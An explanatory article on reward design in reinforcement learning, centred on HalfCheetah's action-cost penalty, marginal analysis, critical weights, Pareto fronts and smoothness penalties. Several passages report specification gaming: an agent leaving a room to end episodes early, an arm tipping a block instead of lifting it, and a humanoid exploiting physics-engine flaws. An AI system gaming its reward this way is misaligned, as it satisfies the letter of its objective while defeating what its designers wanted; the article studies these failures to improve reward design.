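# Reward design in reinforcement learning: how penalty terms such as action costs shape what an agent does

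## How a reward function gives a learner its incentives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, without being shown the correct ones. A designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of experience, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to increase the total. Engineers train walking robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. Designers usually reward progress and also subtract penalty terms for effort, jerky motion or whatever else they want less of. A penalty term takes one line of code to write, but it can change behaviour in ways the designer didn't expect.

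### States, actions and the return

At each discrete step of training, the learner (or agent) receives a description of the state, which is the situation of the robot and its surroundings, and responds with an action. The environment, which may be a simulator or the real world, then moves to the next state. The reward function computes a number from the state, the action and the next state. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The policy is now usually a neural network that maps sensor readings to motor commands, and training adjusts the network.

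No single reward settles what the policy becomes. The algorithm maximises the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, so crouching before a jump would never raise the return, because the crouch takes effort now and the reward for distance comes later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37 per cent as much. Because most environments and many policies involve chance, the objective is strictly the average return over many attempts.

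Each attempt is an episode, which can stop in two ways. A time limit cuts the episode off without ending the task. Termination means that the task itself is over, for instance because a robot has fallen, and the learner loses whatever reward it could still have earned. A termination rule therefore creates incentives even though it contains no reward or penalty. The learner gains by ending early if the remaining steps would bring mostly penalties, and loses if they would bring positive reward. Irpan (2018), then a researcher at Google Brain, recounts a story, acknowledged as second-hand, about a coworker's agent that had to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Inside the room, negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones were hard to reach. The policy learned to leave at once, since a total of zero was better than the negative total it could expect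 from staying.

### The HalfCheetah reward

A simulated robot called HalfCheetah makes a convenient running example, because its reward has only two terms. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation page from the group that maintains the Gymnasium library of test environments, describes a two-dimensional robot of nine body parts and eight joints. The policy drives six of those joints, the thigh, shin and foot at the back and at the front. At each step it receives 17 numbers, the positions and velocities of the body parts, and returns six torques, each between −1 and 1. The stated goal is to run forward as fast as possible. The reward for one step is

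$$r = 1 \times \frac{x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}}}{0.05} \;-\; 0.1 \times \left(a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots + a_6^2\right)$$

where $x$ is the robot's horizontal position in metres, 0.05 is the length of a step in seconds, and $a_1$ to $a_6$ are the six torques. The first term is forward velocity. It pays for progress and turns negative when the robot moves backward. The second is the action cost, also called control cost, which discourages actions that are too large. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, and never terminates early.

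The formula has been stable for years. Both *GEP-PG* (2018) and *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) give the same two terms, with a weight of 0.1 and episodes of 1,000 steps. Different laboratories are therefore mostly testing agents under the same incentives, even where their physics code differs.

The HalfCheetah formula has no term for posture, a regular gait or staying upright, so a fall reduces the reward only by slowing the cheetah down. The one-legged Hopper in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, by contrast, gets extra terms for its height and the angle of its body. The loss from a fall can still be large. *GEP-PG* reports that a cheetah running too fast might fall, so performance can drop suddenly when it is near its best.

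The learning algorithm usually receives one total reward per step, not the formula that produced it. A step at 2.0 metres per second with torques whose squares sum to 3 earns 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. A slower step at 1.75 metres per second, with squares that sum to 0.5, earns 1.75 − 0.05 = 1.7. The two steps are equally good for the purpose of training, so a designer who strongly prefers one has to build that preference into the reward.

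### Why a penalty is a price

The 0.1 in front of the squared torques is the penalty weight. Driving one joint at full torque for one step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, which is exactly what an extra 0.1 metres per second adds over that step. The penalty doesn't rule out any torque in the permitted range, so the policy with the highest return uses full torque whenever this adds more reward than the penalty removes, counting the speed it makes possible later.

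HalfCheetah limits torque with both an action cost and a fixed action range. The action cost is a penalty for applying torque, so it discourages torque that adds little speed, but the policy can still gain by applying torque when the extra speed earns more reward than the penalty removes. The action range is a hard limit from −1 to 1, so the policy cannot apply a torque of 3, however much speed that would add.

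An agent penalized for large torques still has an incentive to thrash about whenever doing so adds more reward than the penalty subtracts, even though designers often intend such a penalty as a prohibition. Whether it does depends on the rest of the reward at least as much as on the penalty. A penalty weight that keeps a slow robot almost still may have little effect on a fast one, since the action cost in HalfCheetah can never exceed 0.6 per step while the velocity term has no such limit. Calling a penalty "strong" or "weak" therefore means little without specifying the other reward terms.

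The Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah*, a multi-objective version of the environment, returns two separate numbers at each step, one for running forward and one for the control cost. The user combines them, which makes their relative weight explicit. Weights of 1.0 and 0.1 reproduce the original task. Other weights would define different tasks with different best policies, and nothing in the robot's physics requires a control-cost weight of 0.1. The maintainers tell users who load a different robot to set this weight to suit that robot, in the Farama Foundation's announcement of the current version, *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*.

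### Where effort penalties come from

The squared action is older than modern reinforcement learning. It comes from optimal control, the mathematical study of how to steer a system at the least cost. In the best-known problem of that field, the linear–quadratic regulator, the engineer minimises

$$J = \int \left( x^\top Q\, x + u^\top R\, u \right) dt$$

where $x$ is the system's deviation from where it should be, $u$ is the control input (a force, say, or a voltage), and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the price of each. The first part charges for being off target and the second for the effort of correcting. Without the second part, the mathematics would favour enormous corrections that no motor could deliver.

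Squared penalties are useful because they treat a push and a pull alike, vary smoothly, and grow more than proportionally with the input, so doubling a torque quadruples its penalty. Most importantly, they make the problem solvable when the system's equations are linear. The best controller then multiplies the current deviation by a fixed matrix, which engineers can compute directly.

HalfCheetah's action cost is the term $u^\top R\, u$ with a weight of 0.1 for every joint and a minus sign in front, since reinforcement learning maximises reward where control theory minimises cost. Reinforcement learning inherited the quadratic form of the penalty and the habit of including one, but not control theory's guarantee. The guarantee doesn't apply here because the dynamics of a running robot that strikes the ground are far from linear, and the other half of the HalfCheetah reward is for speed, with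 no target to settle at.

Designers still penalize effort because they have good reasons to want less of it. Motors drain batteries, and hard, rapidly alternating torques wear out gears and joints. A policy trained in simulation may have to run on a physical machine, which does not respond as cleanly as a simulated one to a command to flip from full forward to full reverse within a twentieth of a second. People also tend to think economical movement looks more natural, which matters in animation and for robots that work near people.

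None of those problems exists in HalfCheetah, which has no battery to drain and no gears to strip. The Farama Foundation says the robot models date from around 2012 and are not realistic. *Gait in Eight* (2025), which describes training four-legged robots directly on the hardware, lists wear and tear, battery depletion and hardware modifications among the changes that a learner on a real machine can adapt to as they happen. They affect a learner in simulation only if someone models them or penalizes something that resembles them. The squared-torque penalty takes the second approach, as a rough substitute for four separate goals.

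### Objective, reward and behaviour

Much confusion about reward design comes from failing to separate three things: the true objective, the proxy reward and the behaviour. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anybody has written it down. The proxy reward is the reward function the designer writes. The behaviour is the policy that training produces. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call these the ideal, the design and the revealed specification, and illustrate them with a robot that has to carry a mug. The designer wants the mug moved within a certain time, with nothing broken. The written objective might encourage a certain distance from other objects and penalise slowness or a wrong final position. What the robot does after training may differ from both. According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind researchers drew the same distinction,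 using the terms "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour".

A reward function can fail to capture what its designer wants. Irpan describes a robot arm that had to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one. The reward for lifting depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and one policy learned to raise that face by tipping the block over instead of lifting it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at DeepMind, call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

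Rewarding speed can cause the same problem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such anecdotes, describes a 2024 case from Batra and colleagues. A simulated humanoid tasked with walking forward as fast as possible moved without using its feet, helped by flaws in the physics engine. This happened even though the task reset the robot when its torso sank too low.

Hand-written rewards can also give low scores to acceptable behaviour. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (2026) trained simulated walkers without any hand-designed reward and used such a reward only to test them afterwards. On a two-legged walker, rival methods reached speeds similar to the new method's by scooting along with the torso low, and they rightly scored almost nothing. On a one-legged hopper, all ten test runs of the new method hopped upright, but some wrongly scored zero because their hopping height was outside the narrow band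 that the reward accepted.

An agent can also fail to learn the behaviour its reward favours, even when the reward is well designed. Irpan shows a HalfCheetah that learned to move forward lying on its back. Irpan guesses that random early actions revealed that falling forward earned more than standing still, and that a single burst of force then produced a flip that earned slightly more again. On this account, once the policy flipped reliably, shuffling along upside down was easier to discover than getting up and running. Each stage improved on the one before, but the policy ended in a local optimum, where every small change lowers the reward even though a much better policy exists further away.

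Chance alone can keep an agent from learning the behavior its reward favors. Irpan ran the same code ten times with different random seeds on the simple task of balancing a pendulum, with a reward that rose steadily as the pendulum neared the vertical, and three of the runs failed. He judged that poor local optima were much more common than faulty rewards. That was one practitioner's impression of the algorithms of 2018, and it is now dated. Two years later Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that newer methods were better at escaping such optima, and the Farama Foundation now describes even the hardest environments in HalfCheetah's family as solved. Better algorithms do not, however, correct a reward that encourages the wrong behavior.

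A robot that shuffles along on its back instead of running may have failed to learn what the reward favours, or the reward may favour shuffling. These two failures can look identical on video, but a designer can tell them apart by comparing what each behaviour would score under the reward as written. If a proper run would score higher, the reward already favours running and the fault lies with the learning. If the shuffle would score higher, more training will only produce a better shuffle, so the designer has to change the reward formula.

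This test is hard to use in practice because often nobody has a proper run to score, and a change to the reward can affect learning as well as the ranking of policies. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change that ranking, but Henderson and colleagues, whose results Irpan cites, found that it can make a significant difference to performance. If a robot moves differently after a designer changes the penalty weight, the change may have affected which behaviour earns the most reward, or only which behaviour the algorithm manages to find.

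## Predicting what an action cost will do

Before training, a designer can often work out which behaviour will earn the most reward under a given penalty. This gives the designer something to compare the trained agent with, though the algorithm may not find that behaviour.

### The most a penalty can take away

For HalfCheetah, multiplication is enough to roughly estimate the effect of the action cost. Full torque on all six joints incurs a penalty of 0.6 per step, so the penalty over a 1,000-step episode is at most 600. A cheetah that runs at 5 metres per second receives a reward of 5 per step from the velocity term, or 5,000 per episode. Even with full torque throughout, its total reward is still 4,400.

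The same figure limits how much the penalty can slow the robot down. A slower, gentler gait earns a higher return than the fastest one only if it reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the reward for speed, and it can reduce the penalty by at most 0.6 per step. So, ignoring discounting, the best gait under this reward is at most 0.6 metres per second slower than the robot's fastest possible gait. For a cheetah with a top speed of 5 metres per second, that is at most 12 per cent. The penalty mainly removes wasted torque, such as two joints straining against each other, because removing it barely slows the robot.

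### The marginal rule

To predict how much torque the best policy uses, a designer can ask what a little more torque would add and what it would cost. Under a penalty of $wa^2$, where $w$ is the penalty weight and $a$ the torque on one joint, the extra penalty per unit of extra torque is the derivative, $2wa$. The best policy adds torque until

$$\frac{d(\text{long-run reward})}{da} = 2wa$$

where the left side counts the reward from speed on this step and all later ones. If the left side is still larger than the right at full torque, the best policy uses full torque.

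In HalfCheetah, the marginal penalty $2wa$ is 0.02 at a torque of 0.1 and 0.2 at a torque of 1, so extra torque adds little to the penalty when torque is low and the most when it is near its maximum. Raising one joint's torque from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.019 to the penalty. If this makes the cheetah 0.002 metres per second faster for the next ten steps, it adds about 0.02 to the return, barely more than the added penalty. The penalty is applied on the same step as the torque, but much of the reward comes later, so a lower discount factor makes the same penalty weight discourage torque more.

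With no action cost, the right side is zero, so if increasing the torque helps at all, the best choice is to increase it to the limit. This can produce bang-bang control, in which a policy uses only the largest and smallest actions allowed. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) compared a policy restricted to those extremes with one that could also choose torques in between, using the task of swinging up a pendulum. Without an action cost, both solved the task, and the restricted policy got the pendulum up faster. With a squared cost, the restricted policy couldn't produce the small torques that were now best, so it kept incurring the penalty after the pendulum had settled.

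The marginal rule also shows why a cap on the speed reward can matter more than the penalty weight. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (2023) includes a benchmark version of HalfCheetah whose speed reward stops increasing at 4 metres per second. Even a tiny penalty weight then gives the learner a reason to drop torque that only pushes its speed above that cap.

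### A model in which the robot suddenly stops

The marginal rule compares each torque with its neighbours, so it can miss a better option further away. Often that option is to do nothing. A small model makes this easy to see. Suppose a robot has a single torque $a$ between 0 and 1, and

$$\text{speed} = k \max(0,\, a - a_0), \qquad r = \text{speed} - w a^2.$$

Here $a_0$ is the torque the robot needs to start moving, perhaps to overcome friction, and $k$ is the speed that each further unit of torque adds. With $k = 2$ and $a_0 = 0.25$, full torque gives 1.5 metres per second.

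Once the robot is moving, each extra unit of torque adds $k$. Setting $k = 2wa$ gives a best moving torque of $a = k/(2w)$, which here is $1/w$. If $1/w$ is above 1, the best moving torque is full torque.

| Penalty weight $w$ | Best torque | Speed | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.667 | 0.83 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| just below 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | just above 0 |
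| above 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the weight from 0.5 to 1 halves the reward but does not change the behaviour. Raising it to 1.5 slows the robot by almost half. At a weight of 2, the best speed drops from 0.5 to zero.

To find this critical weight in general, put $a = k/(2w)$ back into the reward. Moving then earns

$$\frac{k^2}{4w} - k a_0$$

and standing still earns 0. Moving is better as long as $w < k/(4a_0)$, which is 2 with these numbers. At the critical weight the best moving torque is $2a_0$, twice the torque needed to start, so the best policy never creeps along just above the threshold. (The formula assumes that $a_0$ is no more than 0.5. With a higher threshold, the robot goes straight from full torque to standing still, at a weight of $k(1 - a_0)$.)

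As the weight rises, the robot eventually stops abruptly because of the threshold $a_0$. The first quarter of the torque range is penalised but produces no speed, so as the torque increases from zero, the reward first falls, then climbs to a second peak where the robot is moving. A higher weight lowers this second peak but leaves the reward for standing still at zero. When the second peak drops below zero, the best torque jumps straight to zero. If $a_0$ were zero, the robot would slow smoothly, because the reward would have a single peak at $k/(2w)$, which moves towards zero as the weight rises but never reaches it.

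The two peaks also affect learning. Standing still is a local optimum at every positive weight, because a very small torque incurs a penalty without moving the robot. At a weight of 1.5, the robot has to try torques above a third before moving earns more than standing, and a learner that tries only small torques may never discover this. Moving also remains a local optimum up to a weight of 4, so a robot that already walks might keep walking after the designer raises the weight to 2.5, even though it then earns −0.1 and could earn 0 by stopping. A real robot may therefore stop at a lower or higher weight than the calculation predicts.

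A designer can compute a lower bound on the critical weight from one recorded run, without knowing $k$ and $a_0$. At the critical weight, the best moving gait has a reward of exactly zero, so the critical weight equals the highest ratio of speed to summed squared torque that any gait achieves. A cheetah that runs at 5 metres per second on full torque has a ratio of 5/6, or about 0.83. If that gait exists, lying still can't be the best policy until the weight exceeds 0.83, more than eight times the default. A gait that reached the same speed with less torque would raise this bound.

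The switch is hard to predict from the return during training. In the model, the best reward is 0.167 at a weight of 1.5, about 0.0025 at 1.99 and 0 at 2.01, so there is no visible drop where the robot stops. Xu (2025) proved a general version of this in *The Policy Cliff*, a study of language models. If two reward functions differ by at most $\delta$ for every state and action, their best achievable returns differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. But where two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the best policy from one to the other. In a simple example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), the reward is $c$ times the agent's position. The best policy is to go right for any positive $c$ and left for any negative $c$, so changing $c$ affects the policy only if $c$ crosses zero.

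Xu's analysis also shows that a tiny change in the reward can't make the agent jump to an action that was clearly worse before. A designer looking for possible jumps can therefore start with behaviours that score nearly as well as the current best. For an action cost, the obvious one to check is standing still. Some algorithms add a bonus for randomness in the policy, known as entropy regularisation, which smooths out the jump but somewhat lowers the return. Near the critical weight, such a learner would divide its choices between moving and standing still, and shift gradually from one to the other as the weight changes.

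### Which changes to a reward matter

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change which policies are best, whatever the environment's dynamics. So HalfCheetah has the same best policies with weights of 10 and 1 as with weights of 1 and 0.1.

Changing only one weight, by contrast, changes the ratio between the terms. Doubling the forward weight affects the best policy exactly as halving the penalty weight would. The ratio is easy to change by accident. If someone converts the velocity term from metres per second to kilometres per hour, it grows by a factor of 3.6, and a penalty weight of 0.1 then has the effect that 0.028 would have had before. According to the documentation of MO-Gymnasium, the library that contains the two-objective HalfCheetah, the scale of the control cost changed between versions 4 and 5. A weight copied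 from one version to the other may therefore penalize the same actions by a different amount.

The scaling rule holds for learners that maximise only return. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward function leave different kinds of policy unchanged. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal, but it can change a policy trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. If the designer multiplies the reward by ten and leaves the bonus alone, the bonus becomes a tenth as large relative to the reward, and the policy becomes less random.

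Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how behaviours rank if all episodes have the same length. An extra 1 per step adds 1,000 to every HalfCheetah episode, including one that the robot spends lying still. If episodes can end early, the constant can change the ranking, because longer episodes collect more of it. A positive constant then favours staying alive, and a negative one favours ending the episode soon, as the agent in Irpan's story did by walking out of the room.

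### Weights and trade-offs

In the two-objective version of HalfCheetah, each policy has two scores, one for speed and one for how little effort it uses. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on both objectives and higher on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. Along the front, the robot can go faster only by using more effort.

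Maximizing a weighted sum selects a point on this front. On a graph with effort on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis, points that earn the same reward lie on a line whose slope is the penalty weight $w$. The best policy is on the highest such line that touches any achievable point. A heavier penalty makes the lines steeper, so the highest one touches the front further to the left, at lower effort.

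This leads to a useful prediction. Suppose policy A, with total speed $S_A$ and total effort $E_A$, is best at weight $w_1$, and policy B is best at a higher weight $w_2$. Then

$$S_A - w_1 E_A \ge S_B - w_1 E_B \quad\text{and}\quad S_B - w_2 E_B \ge S_A - w_2 E_A.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(w_2 - w_1)(E_A - E_B) \ge 0$, so B uses no more effort than A. The first inequality then shows that B is no faster. If a trained robot uses clearly more total effort after the designer raises the weight, at least one of the two training runs failed to find the best policy.

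Equal weights can still favour one objective over another. In the benchmark with the capped speed, one objective is speed up to 4 metres per second and the other is 4 minus the sum of the squared torques, with a constant of 1 added to each. Weighting them equally makes the penalty on effort, relative to the reward for speed, ten times HalfCheetah's default. The penalty for full torque is then 6 per step, while speed can add at most 4, so running can beat lying still only if the gait's squared torques sum to less than 4.

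Choosing a weight in advance also means judging trade-offs that nobody has seen yet. *Rewarded soups* (2023) describes training a simulated humanoid on velocity minus a multiple of the squared actions, and calls that multiple challenging to set. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that people find it much easier to choose between actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical ones. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, add that someone may want more stability only after watching a robot trained for speed. A single weighted sum produces one fixed trade-off, so researchers have developed methods that produce a set of policies for the designer to choose from.

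### Trade-offs that no weight reaches

Some points on the front are not best at any weight. Suppose the designer in the model above wants a steady walk at 0.3 metres per second, which takes a torque of 0.4, or 0.16 units of effort. No other constant torque gives that speed with less effort, so the walk is on the front if the robot has to hold its torque constant. The marginal rule would require a weight of 2.5, but at that weight the robot earns more by standing still. No weight makes any other speed between 0 and 0.5 best either. On the graph, a straight line from standing still to the half-torque walk passes above all the slower walks, so at any weight, at least one end of the line scores higher than they do.

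A robot that can vary its torque has a better option than the slow walk. If it walks at half torque for 60 per cent of the time and stands still for the rest, its average speed is 0.3 and its average effort is 0.15, slightly less than the steady walk needs, assuming that stopping and starting take no extra time or effort. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case with three actions that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. If the discount factor is above 0.5, alternating between the first two actions scores higher on both objectives than always taking the third.

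Letting policies choose actions at random fills in the dents in the Pareto front. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that, with such policies, the achievable pairs of returns form a convex polygon in problems with finitely many states and actions. Deterministic policies can reach all of its corners. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this convexity as a guarantee that, for every point on the front, some weight recovers it.

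That guarantee doesn't ensure that the learner will settle on the mixture the designer wants. At a weight of exactly 2 in the model, standing still, walking at half torque and every mixture of the two are all optimal, with an average reward of zero, so the learner has no reason to prefer the desired mixture. At any other weight, either standing still or walking at half torque earns more than every mixture. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, accordingly warn that even trying every weight isn't enough to construct the whole front.

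Experiments show the same gaps. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) ran a weighted sum 100 times on an artificial problem with a non-convex front and found only solutions at the two extremes. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) used a version of Deep-Sea Treasure, a grid game in which a submarine trades the value of treasure against the time needed to reach it. Eleven weightings left large gaps in the front, while a method that tracks all undominated returns without summing the objectives missed only one solution.

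These problems are small, and nobody can draw the exact front for HalfCheetah this way. But if a trained robot goes straight from a brisk run to lying still as the weight rises, a finer search over weights may not find a gait in between. In the model, no value of $w$ produces the steady walk at 0.3 metres per second, but capping the torque at 0.4 produces it at any $w$ below about 1.9.

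## Choosing what the penalty measures: action size, change in action, torque or power

The calculations so far assumed a penalty on the squared action. Designers also penalise other quantities, and each penalty favours different behaviour. In the table below, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $\tau$ is the torque at a joint and $\dot q$ is the joint's angular speed. For cost of transport, $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $d$ the distance travelled and $\Delta t$ the length of a step. Each sum is over the joints, and the last is also over all steps of the journey.

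| Penalty | Formula | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Squared action | $\sum a_t^2$ | Spreading effort out in small actions |
| Absolute action | $\sum \lvert a_t \rvert$ | Doing nothing unless the action earns enough |
| Change in action | $\sum (a_t - a_{t-1})^2$ | Holding an action or varying it slowly |
| Second difference | $\sum (a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2})^2$ | Steady ramps, with no sudden turns |
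| Squared torque | $\sum \tau^2$ | Postures and gaits that need little force |
| Mechanical power | $\sum \lvert \tau \dot q \rvert$ | Little force on joints that are moving |
| Cost of transport | $\sum \lvert \tau \dot q \rvert \Delta t \,/\, (m g d)$ | Less work for each metre travelled |

### Size and smoothness

The first four penalties depend only on the sequence of actions, so a few simple sequences are enough to compare them. These are the average penalties per step for a single joint, with actions between −1 and 1 and a penalty weight of 1.

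| Sequence of actions | Squared | Absolute | Change | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full action, held | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half action, held | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Full action and zero on alternate steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Full reversal at every step | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Smooth full-range wave, 20 steps per cycle | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

A joint that reverses from full forward to full backward at every step receives the same squared action penalty as one that pushes steadily at full strength. An action cost like HalfCheetah's therefore doesn't penalize shaking itself, although it does discourage shaking that achieves nothing. A penalty on the change in action reduces shaking but does not penalize constant full torque. Designers who want gentle and smooth motion often include both penalties.

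The second and third rows show how the squared and absolute penalties differ. Half action throughout and full action half the time have the same average size, so the absolute penalty is 0.5 for both. The squared penalty is twice as large for full action half the time.

Smoothness penalties also depend on how often the policy acts. If a designer doubles the control rate, a smooth motion changes half as much per step, so each squared change is a quarter as large. Because there are twice as many steps, the total penalty halves. A penalty on the second difference falls to about an eighth. A weight tuned at 50 actions per second is therefore too weak at 100, even if the robot moves the same way.

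The policy also needs its previous action as an input. Otherwise, the same observation and new action could earn different rewards depending on the previous action, which the policy can't observe.

### What Pontryagin's principle predicts

Squared and absolute penalties look like minor variants of each other, but they lead to different kinds of policy. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from optimal control, shows why. Take a system with one action between −1 and 1 whose state changes according to

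$$\dot s = f(s) + g(s)\,a.$$

Here $f$ describes how the state drifts without any action, and $g$ describes how strongly the action affects it. The designer wants to maximise the total of $r(s) - c(a)$ over time, where $r$ is the reward for the state and $c$ is the action cost.

The principle introduces a quantity $p$, called the costate, which measures how much the rest of the return would rise if the state were nudged slightly in each direction. At every moment, the best action must maximise the Hamiltonian

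$$H = r(s) - c(a) + p^\top \big(f(s) + g(s)\,a\big).$$

Most of this expression doesn't contain $a$ and can be ignored. If we write $b$ for $p^\top g(s)$, the long-run gain from each unit of action, the problem is to choose $a$ to maximise $b\,a - c(a)$.

With no action cost, the expression is $b\,a$, which is linear in $a$ and so is highest at one end of the action range. The best action is therefore 1 when $b$ is positive and −1 when $b$ is negative, a pattern called bang-bang control.

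With an absolute-value penalty $w\lvert a\rvert$, the reward for a positive action is $(b-w)\,a$. This is again linear in $a$, so the full positive action is best if $b$ is greater than $w$. Likewise, the full negative action is best if $b$ is below $-w$. In between, the best action is zero. Engineers call switching between these three actions bang-off-bang control.

With a squared cost $wa^2$, the expression is a curve with a single peak. Setting its slope, $b - 2wa$, to zero gives $a = b/(2w)$, or the nearest limit if that falls outside the range. This is the marginal rule from the previous section, and it produces graded actions. A weight of 0.1 gives:

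| Long-run gain $b$ | No cost | Absolute cost | Squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* uses this argument to explain why trained agents so often choose actions at the limits of their range. The argument has gaps. The principle doesn't determine the action if $b$ stays at exactly zero (or at exactly $w$ under an absolute cost). The argument also assumes continuous time. Learners act in steps, but the researchers found the steps they used short enough for the approximation to hold. Finally, the argument describes the best policy, which a learner may not find.

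### Policies with only two actions

To test the prediction, the researchers replaced the Gaussian policy that standard learning algorithms usually use to choose actions. A Gaussian policy samples each action from a bell curve, with a centre and width set by the network. The replacement could choose only −1 or 1 for each joint, with a probability set by the network. The researchers ran both versions with PPO, SAC and MPO, which received the simulator's state, and with DreamerV2, which learned from images. The eight tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite and included swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, and making a cheetah, a dog, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk or run. Only two of the tasks, the humanoid and one of the cart-and-pole tasks, had an action cost.

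The two-valued policies generally did as well as the Gaussian ones. On the cart-and-pole task with an action cost, however, the two-valued policy kept incurring the penalty after it had raised and balanced the pole, as it did on the pendulum. It also did worse with SAC on the cart-and-pole tasks and with DreamerV2 on the finger task.

On the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, the Gaussian policies consistently chose actions near the limits, although every value in between was available. On the cart-and-pole task, which had an action cost, the Gaussian policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up and near-zero ones to balance it. The humanoid task also had an action cost, but extreme actions still appeared in only some joints and some training runs, so an action cost didn't reliably prevent them.

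The researchers tested whether two-valued policies scored well only because their large actions helped them explore. They trained new policies to copy a finished Gaussian policy, which removes most of the need to explore. Two-valued copies did about as well as Gaussian copies on every task except the humanoid, so in most of these tasks the intermediate actions in the original Gaussian policies contributed little.

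In these simulations, policies that switched abruptly coped about as well as the other kind with changes to mass, body shape and friction, and with delayed, noisy or missing sensor readings. Control engineers would expect such switching to make a robot fragile, but the researchers suggest that the robot's own dynamics smooth out the jumps. However, the simulations did not model gear wear, which is one of the main reasons to avoid abrupt switching on a real machine.

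The researchers then added penalties to the walker and quadruped tasks, on squared action, on the change between successive actions, or on both. The quadruped's actions became smaller and smoother, but the gaits were only slightly more robust to the sensor faults, and the quadruped could score lower on the original reward. This result gives little support for adding a smoothness penalty to make a robot more robust, and is better evidence that the penalty reduces what it measures.

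### When the cost discourages exploration

Action costs caused a more serious failure when reward was rare. The researchers made sparse versions of the cart-and-pole, walker and quadruped tasks. For the walker and quadruped, any reward below 0.5 became zero, so a robot usually earned nothing for moving slightly better than before. They then subtracted half the average squared action from the reward at each step.

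With this penalty, the Gaussian policies failed on all three tasks. They learned to keep their actions small and ended with returns near zero. Policies that could choose zero action or full action in either direction also failed. The two-valued policies solved the tasks.

The difference arises because a two-valued policy always has a squared action of 1 at every joint, so it incurs a penalty of 0.5 on every step. Since that penalty is constant and the episodes have a fixed length, it gives the policy no incentive to move less. A Gaussian policy can raise its reward from −0.5 to 0 by reducing its actions to zero. It finds that improvement at once, but would have to explore much further to find the reward for walking. Walking may still be the best policy under this reward, since its sparse reward can reach 1 per step and outweigh the full penalty, but the penalty stopped the learner from discovering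 this.

The form of policy that theory favours can also be slow to learn. On a pendulum with a cost on the absolute size of the action, the best policy uses only full action in either direction or zero. But a policy restricted to those three values learned much more slowly than a Gaussian policy, because it chose zero too often to explore well.

More recent work also found rough motion without penalties. In *MIMIC-MJX*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated rat to run at a target speed, with no extra terms in the reward. It reached speeds from 0.1 to 2.0 metres per second, but its movement was jittery and unnatural. The researchers obtained a rat-like gait by making the new policy steer a controller that had already learned to imitate recorded rats. That controller was trained with penalties on squared action, change in action and power, alongside the reward for imitation,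 so we can't tell from this comparison how much the penalties contributed. The gait was more natural, but this version could not exceed about 0.6 metres per second, near the upper end of the speeds in the recordings.

### When the action is a target position

In HalfCheetah the action is a torque, so its square is at least loosely related to effort. Many real robots work differently. The policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller turns the target into a torque:

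$$q^{\text{target}} = q^{\text{default}} + \lambda a, \qquad \tau = K_p\,(q^{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q.$$

The joint behaves as if a spring pulled it towards the target while a damper resisted its motion. The constant $\lambda$ sets how far one unit of action moves the target, $K_p$ is the stiffness of the spring and $K_d$ is the strength of the damping. An action of zero sets the target to the default pose, so squared action measures how far the target is from that pose, not how much energy the joint uses.

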